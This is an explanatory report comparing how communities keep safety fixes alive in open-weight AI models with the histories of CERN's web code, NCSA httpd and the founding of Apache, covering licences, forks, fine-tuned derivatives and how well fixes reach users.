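# Community maintenance of safety fixes in open-weight AI models, compared with the CERN web code and the Apache server

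## What is released, what a fix is and what it means for a lineage to survive

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change because its maker has published its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the model learned in training and that determine what it does. Community maintenance means that people outside the maker keep correcting the model, sometimes long after the maker has started working on something else. There is a well-known precedent in ordinary software. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, gave away its web software in 1993, and in 1995 a group of webmasters combined their separate fixes to another free web server, NCSA httpd, to create Apache. Whether a community can maintain safety fixes for open-weight models in the same way depends a good deal on how weights differ from code.

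### Code and weights

Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer carries out. For example, a web server should hand out files only from its public folder, and its code should include a line that checks this. If the check is missing, a stranger who knows the programming language can find where it belongs and add it. Other people can then read the two or three changed lines and judge whether they do what the stranger claims and nothing else.

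Weights have no such place to look. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters (another word for weights), and the largest of its three download formats takes up 2.22 terabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. Anyone can open the file and read any number in it, but no single number stands for a rule such as "do not recommend this drug to children". Each number contributes to many different answers, and anything like such a rule is spread across many numbers. Subtracting one version of a model from another only produces another enormous list of numbers. Researchers can recover some of what goes on inside a model, but to find out what a change did, people mostly have to run the model and look at its answers, which shows them the effect only on the questions they asked.

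Model weights can be compared to a compiled program, the machine-readable file that a company ships while keeping the source to itself. On this view, a model's real source is its training data and training code. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, separates "open weights" from "open source" in roughly this way in *Open Language Models* (2026), where "open source" requires the data and code as well. Hardly any leading model meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for.

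A compiled program is laborious to change without its source, but model weights can be trained further quite easily. This difference matters for maintenance because an outsider who has never seen the original training data can still alter what a model does. However, the outsider can't show others the change in a form they can read to confirm that it does nothing else.

### Forks, patches and derivatives

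Suppose a town library runs a free catalogue program. The project that publishes the program is the library's *upstream*, the original from which other versions descend. A librarian notices that a search for "O'Brien" crashes the program, corrects one line and posts the correction as a *patch*, a small change that other libraries can apply to their own copies. If upstream accepts the patch, the next release includes it and nobody has to apply it separately. If its programmers have stopped responding, the librarian can publish a *fork*, a separately maintained version that includes the correction.

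The same library then downloads an open-weight model to answer readers' enquiries, and trains it a little more on two thousand of its own past replies. This is *fine-tuning*, and the result is a *derivative* of the original model. A copy compressed to fit an old computer is also a derivative, as is a blend of two models' weights. An original release and everything descended from it make up a *lineage*. Models can also have patches, such as a small separate file of weight changes.

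Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open models, hosts more than 3 million models. More than 170,000 of them are derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Hugging Face's own figures, as given in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) summarises an earlier Hugging Face report, which found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime and that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Making a derivative takes an afternoon, but for the comparison with Apache it counts as a fork only if someone is still maintaining it a year later. These figures don't cover maintainers, but probably only a small fraction of the Qwen derivatives have one.

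### Licences, and what they leave out

By default, copyright forbids others to copy or change a work, so an author who wants to allow this has to say so. An author can give up all rights by putting the work in the public domain, as CERN did with its web code in 1993, and anyone may then do anything with it. With a permissive licence, the author keeps the copyright but lets everyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the work, provided they keep the copyright notice. The MIT licence does this in a few short paragraphs. Apache 2.0 is longer, also covers patents, and requires people to mark the files they have changed. Copyleft licences, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, give the same permissions but require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms and make its source code available.

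Under a permissive licence, a company can repair a fault in its own version, sell that version and keep the repair to itself. Copyleft rules that out once the company distributes the program, so other people can get the repair. Neither kind of licence obliges anyone to maintain the program, and nor does placing it in the public domain. MIT, Apache 2.0 and the GPL all disclaim any warranty. A community can't form around a program without permission to fix it, but that permission is far from sufficient.

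The licences are even harder to rely on when applied to weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons, two of which matter here. First, copyright requires a human author, and weights come out of an automated process, so there may be no copyright in them to license. No court has settled this. Second, it is much harder to define what counts as a "derivative" of a model than of a program. The term might cover fine-tuned versions, the model's answers and other models trained on those answers, and a copyleft condition could then apply to all of them.

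One response has been to write licences for models from scratch. In 2025 the Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW, a permissive licence that covers weights, code, documentation and data together. By August 2026 OpenMDW (2026) had counted 48 groups of releases under the licence, and the chip company NVIDIA had said it would use it for future models in four of its model families.

### Open-weight release at the end of 2026

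The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Amazon's Ergo leads among American open models. Amazon (2026) compared it with models including GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), Meta's Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). The best models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google remain closed, and customers can reach them only through a service that the maker or a partner runs.

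How far open models trail closed ones depends on what is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Ergo was 177. Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap is probably somewhat greater. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. The gap looks wider in hacking ability, which matters more for safety. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

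The licences vary more than the word "open" suggests. The terms below come from Lambert's lecture and a Chinese article on the new commercial conditions, 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). Ergo's terms come from TrustList.

| Model | Maker | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Own licence; security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion |
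| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Own licence; separate agreement above a revenue threshold |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Own licence; separate agreement for companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | Own licence; separate agreement above $20 million a year, and limits on use |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 | Google | Apache 2.0 |
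| Ergo | Amazon | Own licence |

Alibaba's two entries show a pattern that 虎嗅网 describes, in which the smaller model stays free of conditions while the flagship acquires them. For Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, the condition applies to companies that run models for other people. It counts the whole company's revenue, not just the share from Kimi, and exempts use inside a company. This may matter for maintenance because firms that host models for paying customers now have to negotiate, and they have both the engineers and a commercial reason to maintain older models.

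Older and smaller models, which make up most downloads, have more permissive licences. Chae and colleagues found that of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 223 were under Apache 2.0, 63 were under MIT and 75 had no explicit licence.

No leading model of 2026 appears to be in the public domain. Everything in the table comes with a licence, and the count by Chae and colleagues has no public-domain category. Its closest category is Creative Commons, with eight models, but Creative Commons terms range from a full public-domain dedication to licences that forbid commercial use, and the count does not separate them. If weights cannot be copyrighted, however, every published model is already in something like the public domain, whatever its maker intended, and conditions such as Moonshot's would hold only as contracts, if at all. Lambert says much of this has never been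 tested in court.

### What counts as a safety fix

People use "safety fix" for changes that have little in common. Some correct faults in the software needed to load and run a model. This software can have ordinary security holes, such as a loading program that runs commands hidden in a model file. The remedy is an ordinary patch that programmers can read.

Other fixes correct unintended harmful behaviour in ordinary use. For example, a parent might ask for the dose of a children's medicine and the model gives the adult dose. The fault is in the weights, so correcting it usually takes further training or a filter around the model that catches the bad answer.

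Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people from deliberately using a working model to cause harm. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A model that can no longer help someone break into a computer network is less useful to that person.

A practical way to tell these apart is to ask whether the person running the copy would install the fix. They would install one for a hole in the loading software, and nearly always one for the wrong dose. Whether they would install a safeguard against misuse depends on who they are. A company that offers a model to the public may want the safeguard to protect its reputation and legal position, even though some of its customers do not. Someone who downloads the weights in order to misuse them will leave it out, so it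 is doubtful that misuse should count as a fault.

### Three tests of survival

A lineage can do well by the usual measures, with downloads and new derivatives every week, even when none of its safety fixes survive. This report therefore applies the same three tests to the early web and AI cases, all based on the fixes rather than the model's popularity.

One test of whether a lineage survives is whether someone, be it the maker, another company or a volunteer, keeps producing fixes after the original release. A single corrected version, however good, is weak evidence of this. Makers have strong reasons to move on, because each new model needs the same engineers as the old one. By Lambert's timeline, Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. In the developer survey that Mozilla published, 24% of 1,411 respondents named ongoing maintenance and updates as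 a challenge with open models, though the question was about upkeep in general, not safety.

*Do the fixes reach the copies in use?* Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). During those twelve days it could correct the model for every customer by changing what it ran on its own machines, but it lost that ability once people could download the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which argues against publishing the weights of the most capable models, points out that a maker can't monitor the use of a downloaded copy, update its safeguards or withdraw it. Someone has to hear of the fix, then fetch and install it for each copy. Old copies also seem to stay around for a long time. In the first part of 2026, none of the 25 most downloaded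 models on Hugging Face had been released that year, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Downloads are only a rough guide to use, but the figure suggests that a fix available only in the newest version will miss many people.

A published code fix can do harm before it reaches users, because the patch shows attackers where the vulnerability is. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. It is less clear whether a published correction to a model's weights would reveal as much, since nobody can read it the way they can read a code patch.

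A fix to a model's weights may not survive the next version or the next round of fine-tuning. In source code, once the upstream project has accepted a patch, later versions include it unless somebody takes it out. A fork whose patches were not accepted has to apply them again to every new release, which is tedious, but its maintainers can see whether each one still fits. With weights, a maker may train its next model afresh, and the new model will then lack any correction that outsiders made to the old one. Fine-tuning can also undo a correction without anyone meaning it to. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, and they conclude that an evaluation of the original model is weak evidence about its derivatives. Testing a fix in the original model must likewise be weak evidence that its derivatives still have the fix. If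 the town library starts from a corrected model and trains it on its two thousand replies, the only way to find out whether the correction is still there is to test the library's own version.

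## CERN's release of the web code, 1993 to 1995

In early 1993 the World Wide Web was a small system for sharing documents, which Tim Berners-Lee had created for physicists at CERN. The software that CERN gave away that spring had three parts. The *server* stored documents and sent them on request. The *line-mode browser* was a text-only program for reading them that worked even on the simplest terminals. The *library of common code*, later called libwww, contained routines that both browsers and servers needed, such as fetching a document over a network. Other programmers could use it to build their own browsers.

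### From a price list to the public domain

Three months before the release, CERN was still planning to charge some users. In *World-Wide Web distribution conditions* (1993), Berners-Lee and Cailliau circulated draft terms that put the line-mode browser and the basic server under the GPL, and the library under a related licence for libraries. A company that used the web only internally would have paid 500 ECU (the European Currency Unit, a forerunner of the euro) for a single licence, or 25,000 ECU for a site with up to 500 users. Firms that wanted to build products on the code could pay, share the source code of a related product, or send a programmer to CERN for at least six months.

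CERN accepted no obligation to maintain the software, but physicists and academic institutes that made substantial changes were supposed to tell CERN so that it could make the same changes in the original. CERN left this rule, which would have given outsiders a way to get their fixes upstream, out of the final release.

Gopher, a rival system from the University of Minnesota that let people find documents through menus, was far more popular than the web at the time. According to The History of the Web, the university announced licence fees for some commercial uses in February 1993. The licence still let anyone use, copy and modify the software for non-commercial purposes. The fee for businesses was hundreds or thousands of dollars, according to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016), so it was in the same range as much of CERN's draft price list.

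The fee applied more narrowly than many people thought. McCahill, who led the Gopher team, explained in *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD* (1993) that it covered only Minnesota's own server program, and that other people had written Gopher servers and could set their own terms. By then, users who had contributed code felt betrayed. Bob Alberti, one of the team's programmers, told MinnPost that the affair "socially killed Gopher".

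On 30 April 1993 two CERN directors, Walter Hoogland and Helmut Weber, signed a declaration releasing three components of the web code without charging fees or using the GPL. CERN gave up all intellectual property rights in the components and allowed anyone to use, copy, modify and redistribute them, as Dinmore recounts in *30 years of a free and open Web* (2023). Berners-Lee announced the release a week later in *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain* (1993), and said CERN's purpose was to further compatibility, common practices and standards. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today* (2013), he recalled that people worried about the web's terms had been stopping him in the corridors at technical meetings.

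Hoogland later called the public release the source of the web's success. The figures suggest that free terms helped but were only one cause. Gopher traffic still grew by 997% in 1993, according to Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*, and there were 6,958 known Gopher servers by April 1994. The web had just over 500 servers in late 1993, according to CERN. Web traffic grew by 341,634% that year, but in January it had made up only 0.002% of traffic on the internet's American backbone. Lee lists the fees as one cause among several. Another was Mosaic, the graphical browser released in 1993 by NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois.

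The loss of contributors was probably more serious for Gopher's maintenance. Its core team never had more than six people, who also had to answer the university's computer helpline, and code from users had helped them keep up. CERN's team was also small, but after April 1993 contributors had no reason to fear that CERN would later charge them for their own improvements.

### Copyright returns in November 1994

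Berners-Lee left CERN in the summer of 1994 to set up the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and François Flückiger took over the CERN team. On 15 November, Flückiger announced in *Distribution of CERN WWW software* (1994) that new versions would stay free of charge but that CERN would keep the copyright. He said CERN was keeping it to prevent others from making free software proprietary and denying users their rights.

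The licence that followed was fully permissive, according to Smith and Flückiger's *Licensing the Web*. A company could still make a closed product from the code if it kept a sentence crediting CERN.

CERN did secure credit for its code, but Hallam-Baker, a CERN developer, complained in *Re: Distribution of CERN WWW software* (1994) that many people didn't know Mosaic and other products were built on it. As a result, programmers were unaware that they could get the core of a browser or server from CERN for free. He also reported that Richard Stallman, who wrote the GPL, had worried about the library being in the public domain and recommended the GPL instead. Hallam-Baker thought the GPL would not work for an international organisation, although a CERN draft had proposed it less than two years earlier.

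Some users disliked even this mild change. Tony Sanders, of the software company BSDI, suspected that CERN was about to start charging for access. He wrote that the code is "either free or it's restricted", in a message quoted by Martin-Flatin (1994) in *Re: Distribution of CERN WWW software*. He also saw no reason to change the terms, arguing that the web had grown at a phenomenal rate with its code in the public domain.

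CERN later decided that the permissive licence was a mistake. Smith and Flückiger write that it helped to spread the software but did not encourage people to return their improvements, so CERN now mostly uses copyleft licences, including the GPL.

This judgement is plausible, but it probably overstates the importance of the licence. Copyleft would have required anyone who distributed a modified version to make its source code available to recipients, but it would not have required them to send fixes to CERN or given CERN the staff to review and merge them. Apache's contributors pooled their fixes even though they also worked under permissive terms.

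### The server after the move to MIT

By 1994 Cailliau could see that CERN could not continue core development without outside help. Lee writes that the laboratory could not stay deeply involved because it was about to build the Large Hadron Collider, its new particle accelerator. In March 1995 Henrik Frystyk Nielsen, the library's main developer, published version 3.0. He wrote in CERN's *ANNOUNCEMENT of Library of Common Code 3.0* that this was his last release from Geneva because he was joining W3C the following week.

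MIT released the next version of the server in July 1995, under a permissive licence close to CERN's. Outsiders who wanted a change included in the official version now had to sign a form giving MIT permission to use it, according to an announcement quoted by Promitzer. A year earlier, Nielsen had simply thanked several outsiders by name for their fixes when he released version 3.0 in *ANNOUNCEMENT OF CERN HTTP DAEMON 3.0* (1994). The form was a small obstacle, but a strange one to put in front of volunteers when the staff were about to move on to something else.

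In May 1996 W3C released Jigsaw, a new server written in Java, and on 15 July it released the last version of the old server, according to W3C's *CERN httpd*. That version contained bug fixes, but in the accompanying notes W3C told users that there was no support and that they could "take it or leave it". W3C said it might still issue security patches.

That December somebody reported a security hole in the server's access protection on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security reports. Hallam-Baker, who had moved to MIT, replied in *Re: Security vulnerability in CERN httpd access protection* (1996) that nobody had worked on the server for a very long time and that he did not recommend using it. He pointed to Apache, which was attracting more active interest, and suggested writing a module that would let it replace the CERN server. Ari Luotonen, the CERN server's main author, had by then written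 a better commercial server.

Anyone could have taken over maintenance of the CERN server, since the code was public and its licence allowed it. No group seems to have done so, although Debian, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, was still packaging it in 1999. Webmasters had little reason to repair the CERN server when they could switch to Apache for free. W3C's page still lists a fault in how the final version handles dates after 1999.

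### The library and Lynx

The library lasted much longer, in several versions that diverged. Frystyk and Lie reported in *Towards a Uniform Library of Common Code* (1994) that by October 1994 many programs contained their own modified copies, and that the additions were often incompatible or duplicated each other. CERN had started working with developers from NCSA, Spyglass (a software company), and the Lynx and OmniWeb browsers to merge them.

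The merger did not succeed, at least for Lynx, a text-only browser that the University of Kansas had built on an early version of the library, according to the browser's own site. In December 1996 Lynx still used a heavily modified version 2.14 of the library, with most of the changes made by one contributor, Foteos Macrides. Weide, another Lynx developer, described his attempt to move to W3C's newer library in *Re: Historical question about libwww used in Lynx* (1996). His experimental version supported the newer web protocol but could not yet submit forms that used the POST method or log in to protected pages, and it garbled some web addresses.

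In 1997, W3C expected to make no further changes to its own version of the library except security fixes. Outsiders kept contributing, however, and added encrypted connections, among other things. W3C stopped work in September 2003 and handed the library to its users in January 2004. The first community release, on 21 October 2005, fixed a security hole, according to W3C's *Libwww*.

After that there was little activity. W3C's *www-lib@w3.org from January to March 2013* (2013) lists one message to the library's mailing list in those three months. In it, José Kahan, who had looked after the library at W3C, announced that the code had moved to GitHub. The latest release listed in Wikipedia's *Libwww* dates from June 2017, and Kahan is the only developer named there. So the community that inherited the library may have consisted largely of Kahan.

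The line-mode browser mostly served as an example of how to use the library, and CERN released the two together. The CERN code that has survived best is in Lynx, a fork whose developers never managed to rejoin upstream. Lynx is still in use, and volunteers maintain it. Debian's copy includes Riordan and Luotonen's *HTUU.c*, a small file for encoding data as text that Luotonen adapted for the library at CERN in 1993.

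### Apache does not descend from CERN's code

Apache descends from NCSA httpd, a program by Rob McCool that was separate from CERN's server. McCool announced a test version in *NCSA httpd version 0.3* (1993) on 22 April 1993, eight days before the CERN declaration, and placed it in the public domain. It had about 500 lines of source code, or 800 with support for Gopher. He had already fixed three security holes, and he invited readers to break into the server and tell him how they did it.

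McCool later explained, in an interview quoted in the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF History Project*, why NCSA wanted its own server. "Marc", presumably Mosaic co-author Marc Andreessen, thought CERN's server was too large and complex and that something small would help the web spread.

NCSA's server may still contain traces of CERN code. McCool said he took "some ideas/code/etc." from a number of people across the web, whom he did not name. But a 500-line program can't have contained much of the CERN library. In a later version, the file of text-handling routines, McCool's *str.c* (1993), has only his name at the top. The confusion probably comes from NCSA's browser, Mosaic, which did include the CERN library.

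Apache did, in a sense, need CERN's permission to use the web's protocol. Berners-Lee understood the declaration to cover the protocol as well as the code, so that anyone could write a compatible browser or server without paying. If CERN had charged for the protocol, NCSA's separate program might not have remained free for others to build on.

### How far the fixes travelled

Fixes for the server stopped soon after July 1996, but the library received them until at least 2005, and Lynx's copy still does. Getting fixes to users was harder than producing them. W3C published the last server release only as source code, so every webmaster had to hear about it, download it and compile it. Even CERN's own server could not use version 3.0 of the library and had to stay on version 2.17, so a repair made only in the newer version would not have reached the server until somebody copied it back.

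Programmers could at least read a repair and so copy it to another version of the code. The Linux distributor openmamba kept a patch for the 2005 security hole as a separate file and applied it to the older library, version 5.4.0. It rebuilt the package in 2011 with the patch still included.

Even the legal permission was not always distributed with the code. When Lynx's developers wanted to know what terms applied to the CERN parts of their program, Weide reported in *Re: More on lynx copyright* (1999) that he had found the 1993 declaration in an old Debian package. It was missing from the current package, and he found no other copy in a brief web search. He could not tell whether it covered the version that Lynx had started from, but the volunteers continued their work anyway.

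The release let anyone do all this without asking CERN, but it did not provide people to do the work. Gopher's history suggests that a program's original terms do not determine whether it will be maintained, since Gopher found new maintainers even though its fees had driven people away. The Minnesota software eventually came under the GPL, and Debian credits John Goerzen and other developers with work on it from 2000 to 2005, years after W3C had given up on the CERN server. Debian still packages Gopher.

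## How patches to the NCSA server became Apache

NCSA httpd also lost its main programmer while much of the web depended on the server. Rob McCool left NCSA in mid-1994 for the company that became Netscape, and development stalled. That October, 90% of the webmasters in a straw poll at a web conference in Chicago were using NCSA's server, according to a handbook that MacManus quotes in *1995*, a history of that year's server market.

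The source code of version 1.3 was in the public domain, so webmasters corrected it themselves. Brian Behlendorf, who ran *Wired* magazine's website, HotWired, wrote a patch because the server could not check passwords for as many readers as the site had. Other webmasters had written their own patches, and they exchanged them on CERN's www-talk mailing list, according to a slide titled *Once upon a time ... mid 1994* by Roy Fielding, one of Apache's founders. Some people sent their patches to NCSA, which did not add them to its server, according to Apache Week (1996), a newsletter for Apache's users.

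Much of this work was duplicated. Robert Thau, a graduate student at MIT, wrote on 28 February 1995 that people were "fixing the same bugs and deficiencies over and over, at different sites". Østerlie (2002) quotes his message in *The User-Developer Convergence*, a thesis that follows the project's first year through its archived emails.

The patches also conflicted with each other. A patch lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file, so it fits only the version its author started from. In Østerlie's example, Brian corrects a bug and sends the patch to Cliff, who applies it, finds another bug and makes his own patch from the corrected file. Meanwhile, Robert has corrected something else in the original file. If he wants Cliff's correction, he first has to apply Brian's, and combine the two versions by hand wherever he and Brian have changed the same lines. By early 1995 so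 many patches depended on other patches that webmasters could hardly share them any more.

### Voting on patches

In February 1995 eight volunteers agreed to collect the patches into one version. Behlendorf and Cliff Skolnick set up a mailing list, new-httpd, and a shared directory on a machine in California, with bandwidth donated by HotWired. *The Apache Group* (Fielding, 1997) lists the founders and their jobs. Behlendorf was at HotWired and Skolnick at Sun Microsystems. Randy Terbush worked for an internet provider in Nebraska, Rob Hartill for the Los Alamos laboratory and Andrew Wilson for the publisher Elsevier. Thau, David Robinson and Fielding were doctoral students.

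The group did not set out to replace NCSA. According to another of Fielding's slides, *Once upon a time ... Feb. 1995*, one of its aims was to give feedback to NCSA's new server team. Thau thought the group's biggest problem was the test version of httpd 1.4 that NCSA had announced, because a working upstream project might leave the group with no reason to exist.

For the first two weeks the members had trouble keeping track of who was doing what. Thau and Skolnick were collecting patches on separate servers. In mid-March Skolnick proposed numbering every patch, circulating a daily list of changes and holding a weekly vote on what to include. Thau worried that reviewing every small fix would make the group as slow as NCSA had been. They adopted the numbering and the votes and dropped the rest of his proposal.

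Under this system, anyone could upload a patch. Other developers tested it on their own servers, then voted +1 to include it, 0 if they had no preference, or −1 to veto it. A patch needed at least three +1 votes and no vetoes to pass. One volunteer, the vote coordinator, opened each round of voting and set a deadline. Another, the version builder, applied the approved patches to the last release, raised the version number and put the result in the shared directory for everyone to download.

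Three people were enough to approve a fix while the others were busy with their jobs, but any one developer who found a problem could stop it. *Development Process Evolution*, also by Fielding, notes that separating the roles let people take turns at them, which mattered because volunteers got tired.

Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb write in *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development* (2000) that the group consciously tried to solve its "process issues" before development started. Fielding was there, and the earliest discussions took place in private emails that are not in the archive. Still, the messages Østerlie read suggest that the members worked out most of the process as they went along.

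Apache's change log dates the group's first version, 0.2, to 18 March 1995. This version consisted of NCSA httpd 1.3 with patches from seven named people and from CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to computer security problems. Terbush announced the first public release, 0.6.2, on 27 April. It was already running at HotWired, MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and two film databases, among other sites, so the developers had tried it on working websites before releasing it publicly. Webmasters who wanted the fixes could now download one program instead of hunting for compatible patches.

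In *The Apache HTTP Server Project*, Fielding and Kaiser (1997) call the voting process effective at controlling quality but cumbersome, because patches often overlapped or failed over minor problems, which caused weeks of delay. In January 1996 the group moved its code to CVS, a system that stores files centrally and records each change to them. Core developers could then add changes directly to the shared code. CVS emailed the changed lines to a list that anyone could join, and changes were often reviewed after they had been added.

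### Thau's redesign

The project almost failed in its first summer. NCSA's code had not been built for the features people were adding. In late April, Skolnick wrote that he was not proud of the patches he had to make but saw no clean way to fit them in. Østerlie found that traffic on the mailing list halved between April and May, and by June had fallen to a quarter of April's level. Votes lapsed because nobody was sending in patches, although the server still had serious faults.

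Hartill kept the project going almost alone. At the low point he wrote 26% of all messages and started 44% of the discussions. Version 0.7.2 went through eleven corrections in two weeks, and a user of one corrected version still reported that images would sometimes hang.

In mid-June Thau showed the others Shambhala, a server he had been writing on his own. Its core did little more than receive requests and send pages. Shambhala handled each request in stages, and at each stage separate pieces of code called *modules* could add something, such as a password check. Webmasters could therefore try a new feature without changing the core, and anyone who didn't want the feature could leave its module out. Shambhala was unstable at first and lacked many of Apache's features, but developers started moving to it within weeks. The group adopted it as Apache 0.8.0 on 16 July 1995, according to the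 Apache change log.

Replacing the code could easily have undone months of fixes, much as training a new model from scratch can. Some of the old faults disappeared because Thau's design removed their causes. The developers had to transfer the other fixes to the new design themselves, and according to Mockus and colleagues, they moved all the existing features across. They could do this because they could read the earlier changes, and most of the people who had made them were still on the mailing list.

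For several weeks Thau alone decided what went into the new code. On 22 August he held the first vote in more than a month. Fielding's timeline lists voting as "restored" in January 1997, so it had probably lapsed again by then. The project evidently got by for long periods without its voting rules, the best-known part of its early history, as long as somebody was willing to merge the patches.

At the start of October, Hartill proposed a timetable for version 1.0. Few people replied, and some members objected that the code needed more testing. On 26 October he told the list that he would not suggest any more timetables. He tried again in mid-November, and this time the others joined in.

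Sources disagree about when version 1.0 appeared. The Apache HTTP Server Project gives 1 December 1995, Østerlie gives 2 December, and Mockus and colleagues give January 1996. December must be right, because Behlendorf's original announcement, *Announcing* (1995), is dated 2 December, and he sent it late in the evening of 1 December, California time. The January date may come from the move to CVS that month. Behlendorf wrote that 1.0 contained no major advances over the previous versions, only a lot of bug fixes.

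### NCSA's later versions

Meanwhile, NCSA had resumed work on its own server. Brandon Long and Beth Frank from its new development team joined Apache's mailing list in March 1995 as honorary members so the two projects could share ideas and fixes. NCSA fixed the security hole of February 1995 in version 1.3R, then concentrated on speed. The old server made a new copy of itself for every request, which was slow on a busy site. NCSA explained at the time that version 1.4 started several copies in advance and handed requests to them. Apache adopted a similar approach.

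Version 1.5.2 of NCSA's server contained code from Apache, used with permission, according to the notes NCSA distributed with it. So by then the original project was taking improvements from its own fork.

Code may not have moved as easily in the other direction. Version 1.3 had been in the public domain, but in a licence attached to its server, NCSA (1995) kept the copyright and allowed free use only for academic, research and internal business purposes. People who passed on copies could not charge for them. A company that wanted to build a product on the server, or an internet provider unsure whether hosting customers' websites counted as internal business, had a reason to prefer Apache.

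No one seems to have surveyed webmasters about why they chose Apache over NCSA's server, but the trade press of 1996 suggests some reasons. CNET's *Netscape fixes Apache in its sights* (1996) reported that internet providers liked Apache because it was better at running websites with different domain names on a single server. WebWeek, reprinted in the Apache Group's *Apache in the News*, found Apache's users "fiercely loyal" and impressed by how quickly the developers added features and dealt with bugs. The group picked favourable quotations, but the market figures are consistent with them.

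Switching from NCSA's server to Apache was also easy. In *Design considerations for the Apache Server API*, Thau (1996) describes the two as highly compatible, so a webmaster could largely replace one with the other. Switching from the CERN server was harder, since the module Hallam-Baker had in mind was still only a suggestion in December 1996.

The British company Netcraft has surveyed web servers since 1995 by finding as many sites as it can and recording which software each one uses. The table's figures for August 1995 come from Østerlie, who does not state CERN's exact share. The rest come from *Usage share of web servers (Source Netcraft) 1995-2005*, a chart that the Wikimedia contributor Ade56facc compiled from Netcraft's data. Ade56facc rounded the figures and estimated some of CERN's from neighbouring months.

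| Month | NCSA | CERN | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 57% | over 18% | 3% |
| October 1995 | 44% | 16% | 11% |
| January 1996 | 36% | 12% | 20% |
| April 1996 | 26% | 9% | 29% |
| July 1996 | 20% | 7% | 35% |
| January 1997 | 11% | 3% | 42% |
| January 1998 | 4% | not given | 45% |
| January 1999 | 1% | not given | 54% |

Apache overtook NCSA in April 1996, a year after its first public release. The web was growing so fast that NCSA's falling share is a misleading guide to how many users it lost. Netcraft's *Why do you need so many sites?*, a review of the survey's first year, reports that NCSA's share fell from 57% to 18% while the number of sites using its server rose from 10,835 to 62,430. Many of Apache's users must have been people setting up new websites.

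The number of NCSA sites also seems to have held up for some time after that. Fielding and Kaiser report that Apache and its derivatives ran more than half a million sites in June 1997, or 46% of the survey, which puts the total at about 1.1 million. Applying NCSA's 6% share that July to this total gives a rough estimate of 65,000 sites, about as many as a year earlier.

By January 1998 nobody at NCSA was supporting those copies. NCSA's *Private document* (2004), an automatic reply last updated that month, told people who wrote to the server's old address that the server was "no longer a supported product" and that they should look at Apache instead. NCSA's server still ran 4% of the sites in the survey at the time, probably tens of thousands. Apache's developers kept producing fixes, but these sites got them only if their webmasters switched to Apache.

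### Who did the work

Mockus and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of how Apache was maintained. The developers rarely met or telephoned, so nearly everything they did left an electronic record. The researchers collected almost 50,000 messages from the developers' mailing list up to May 1999, the log of every change to the code since February 1996, and the database in which users reported problems. Fielding, a founder of Apache, co-wrote the study, so its description of the group is partly an insider's account, but its counts come from the archives.

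Altogether, 388 people contributed code. The 15 most active made 83% of all changes and wrote 88% of the added lines, but they made only 66% of the changes that responded to a problem report. Those 695 changes came from 182 people, while the other 6,092 came from 249. Mockus and colleagues think outsiders can repair faults more easily than they can add features because a repair is less likely to interfere with other people's work.

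Few of these outsiders stayed. The researchers split the record at the start of 1998. In each period, 49 people made more than one repair, but only 20 did so in both. Apache could rely on a steady supply of occasional helpers, but not on any particular one.

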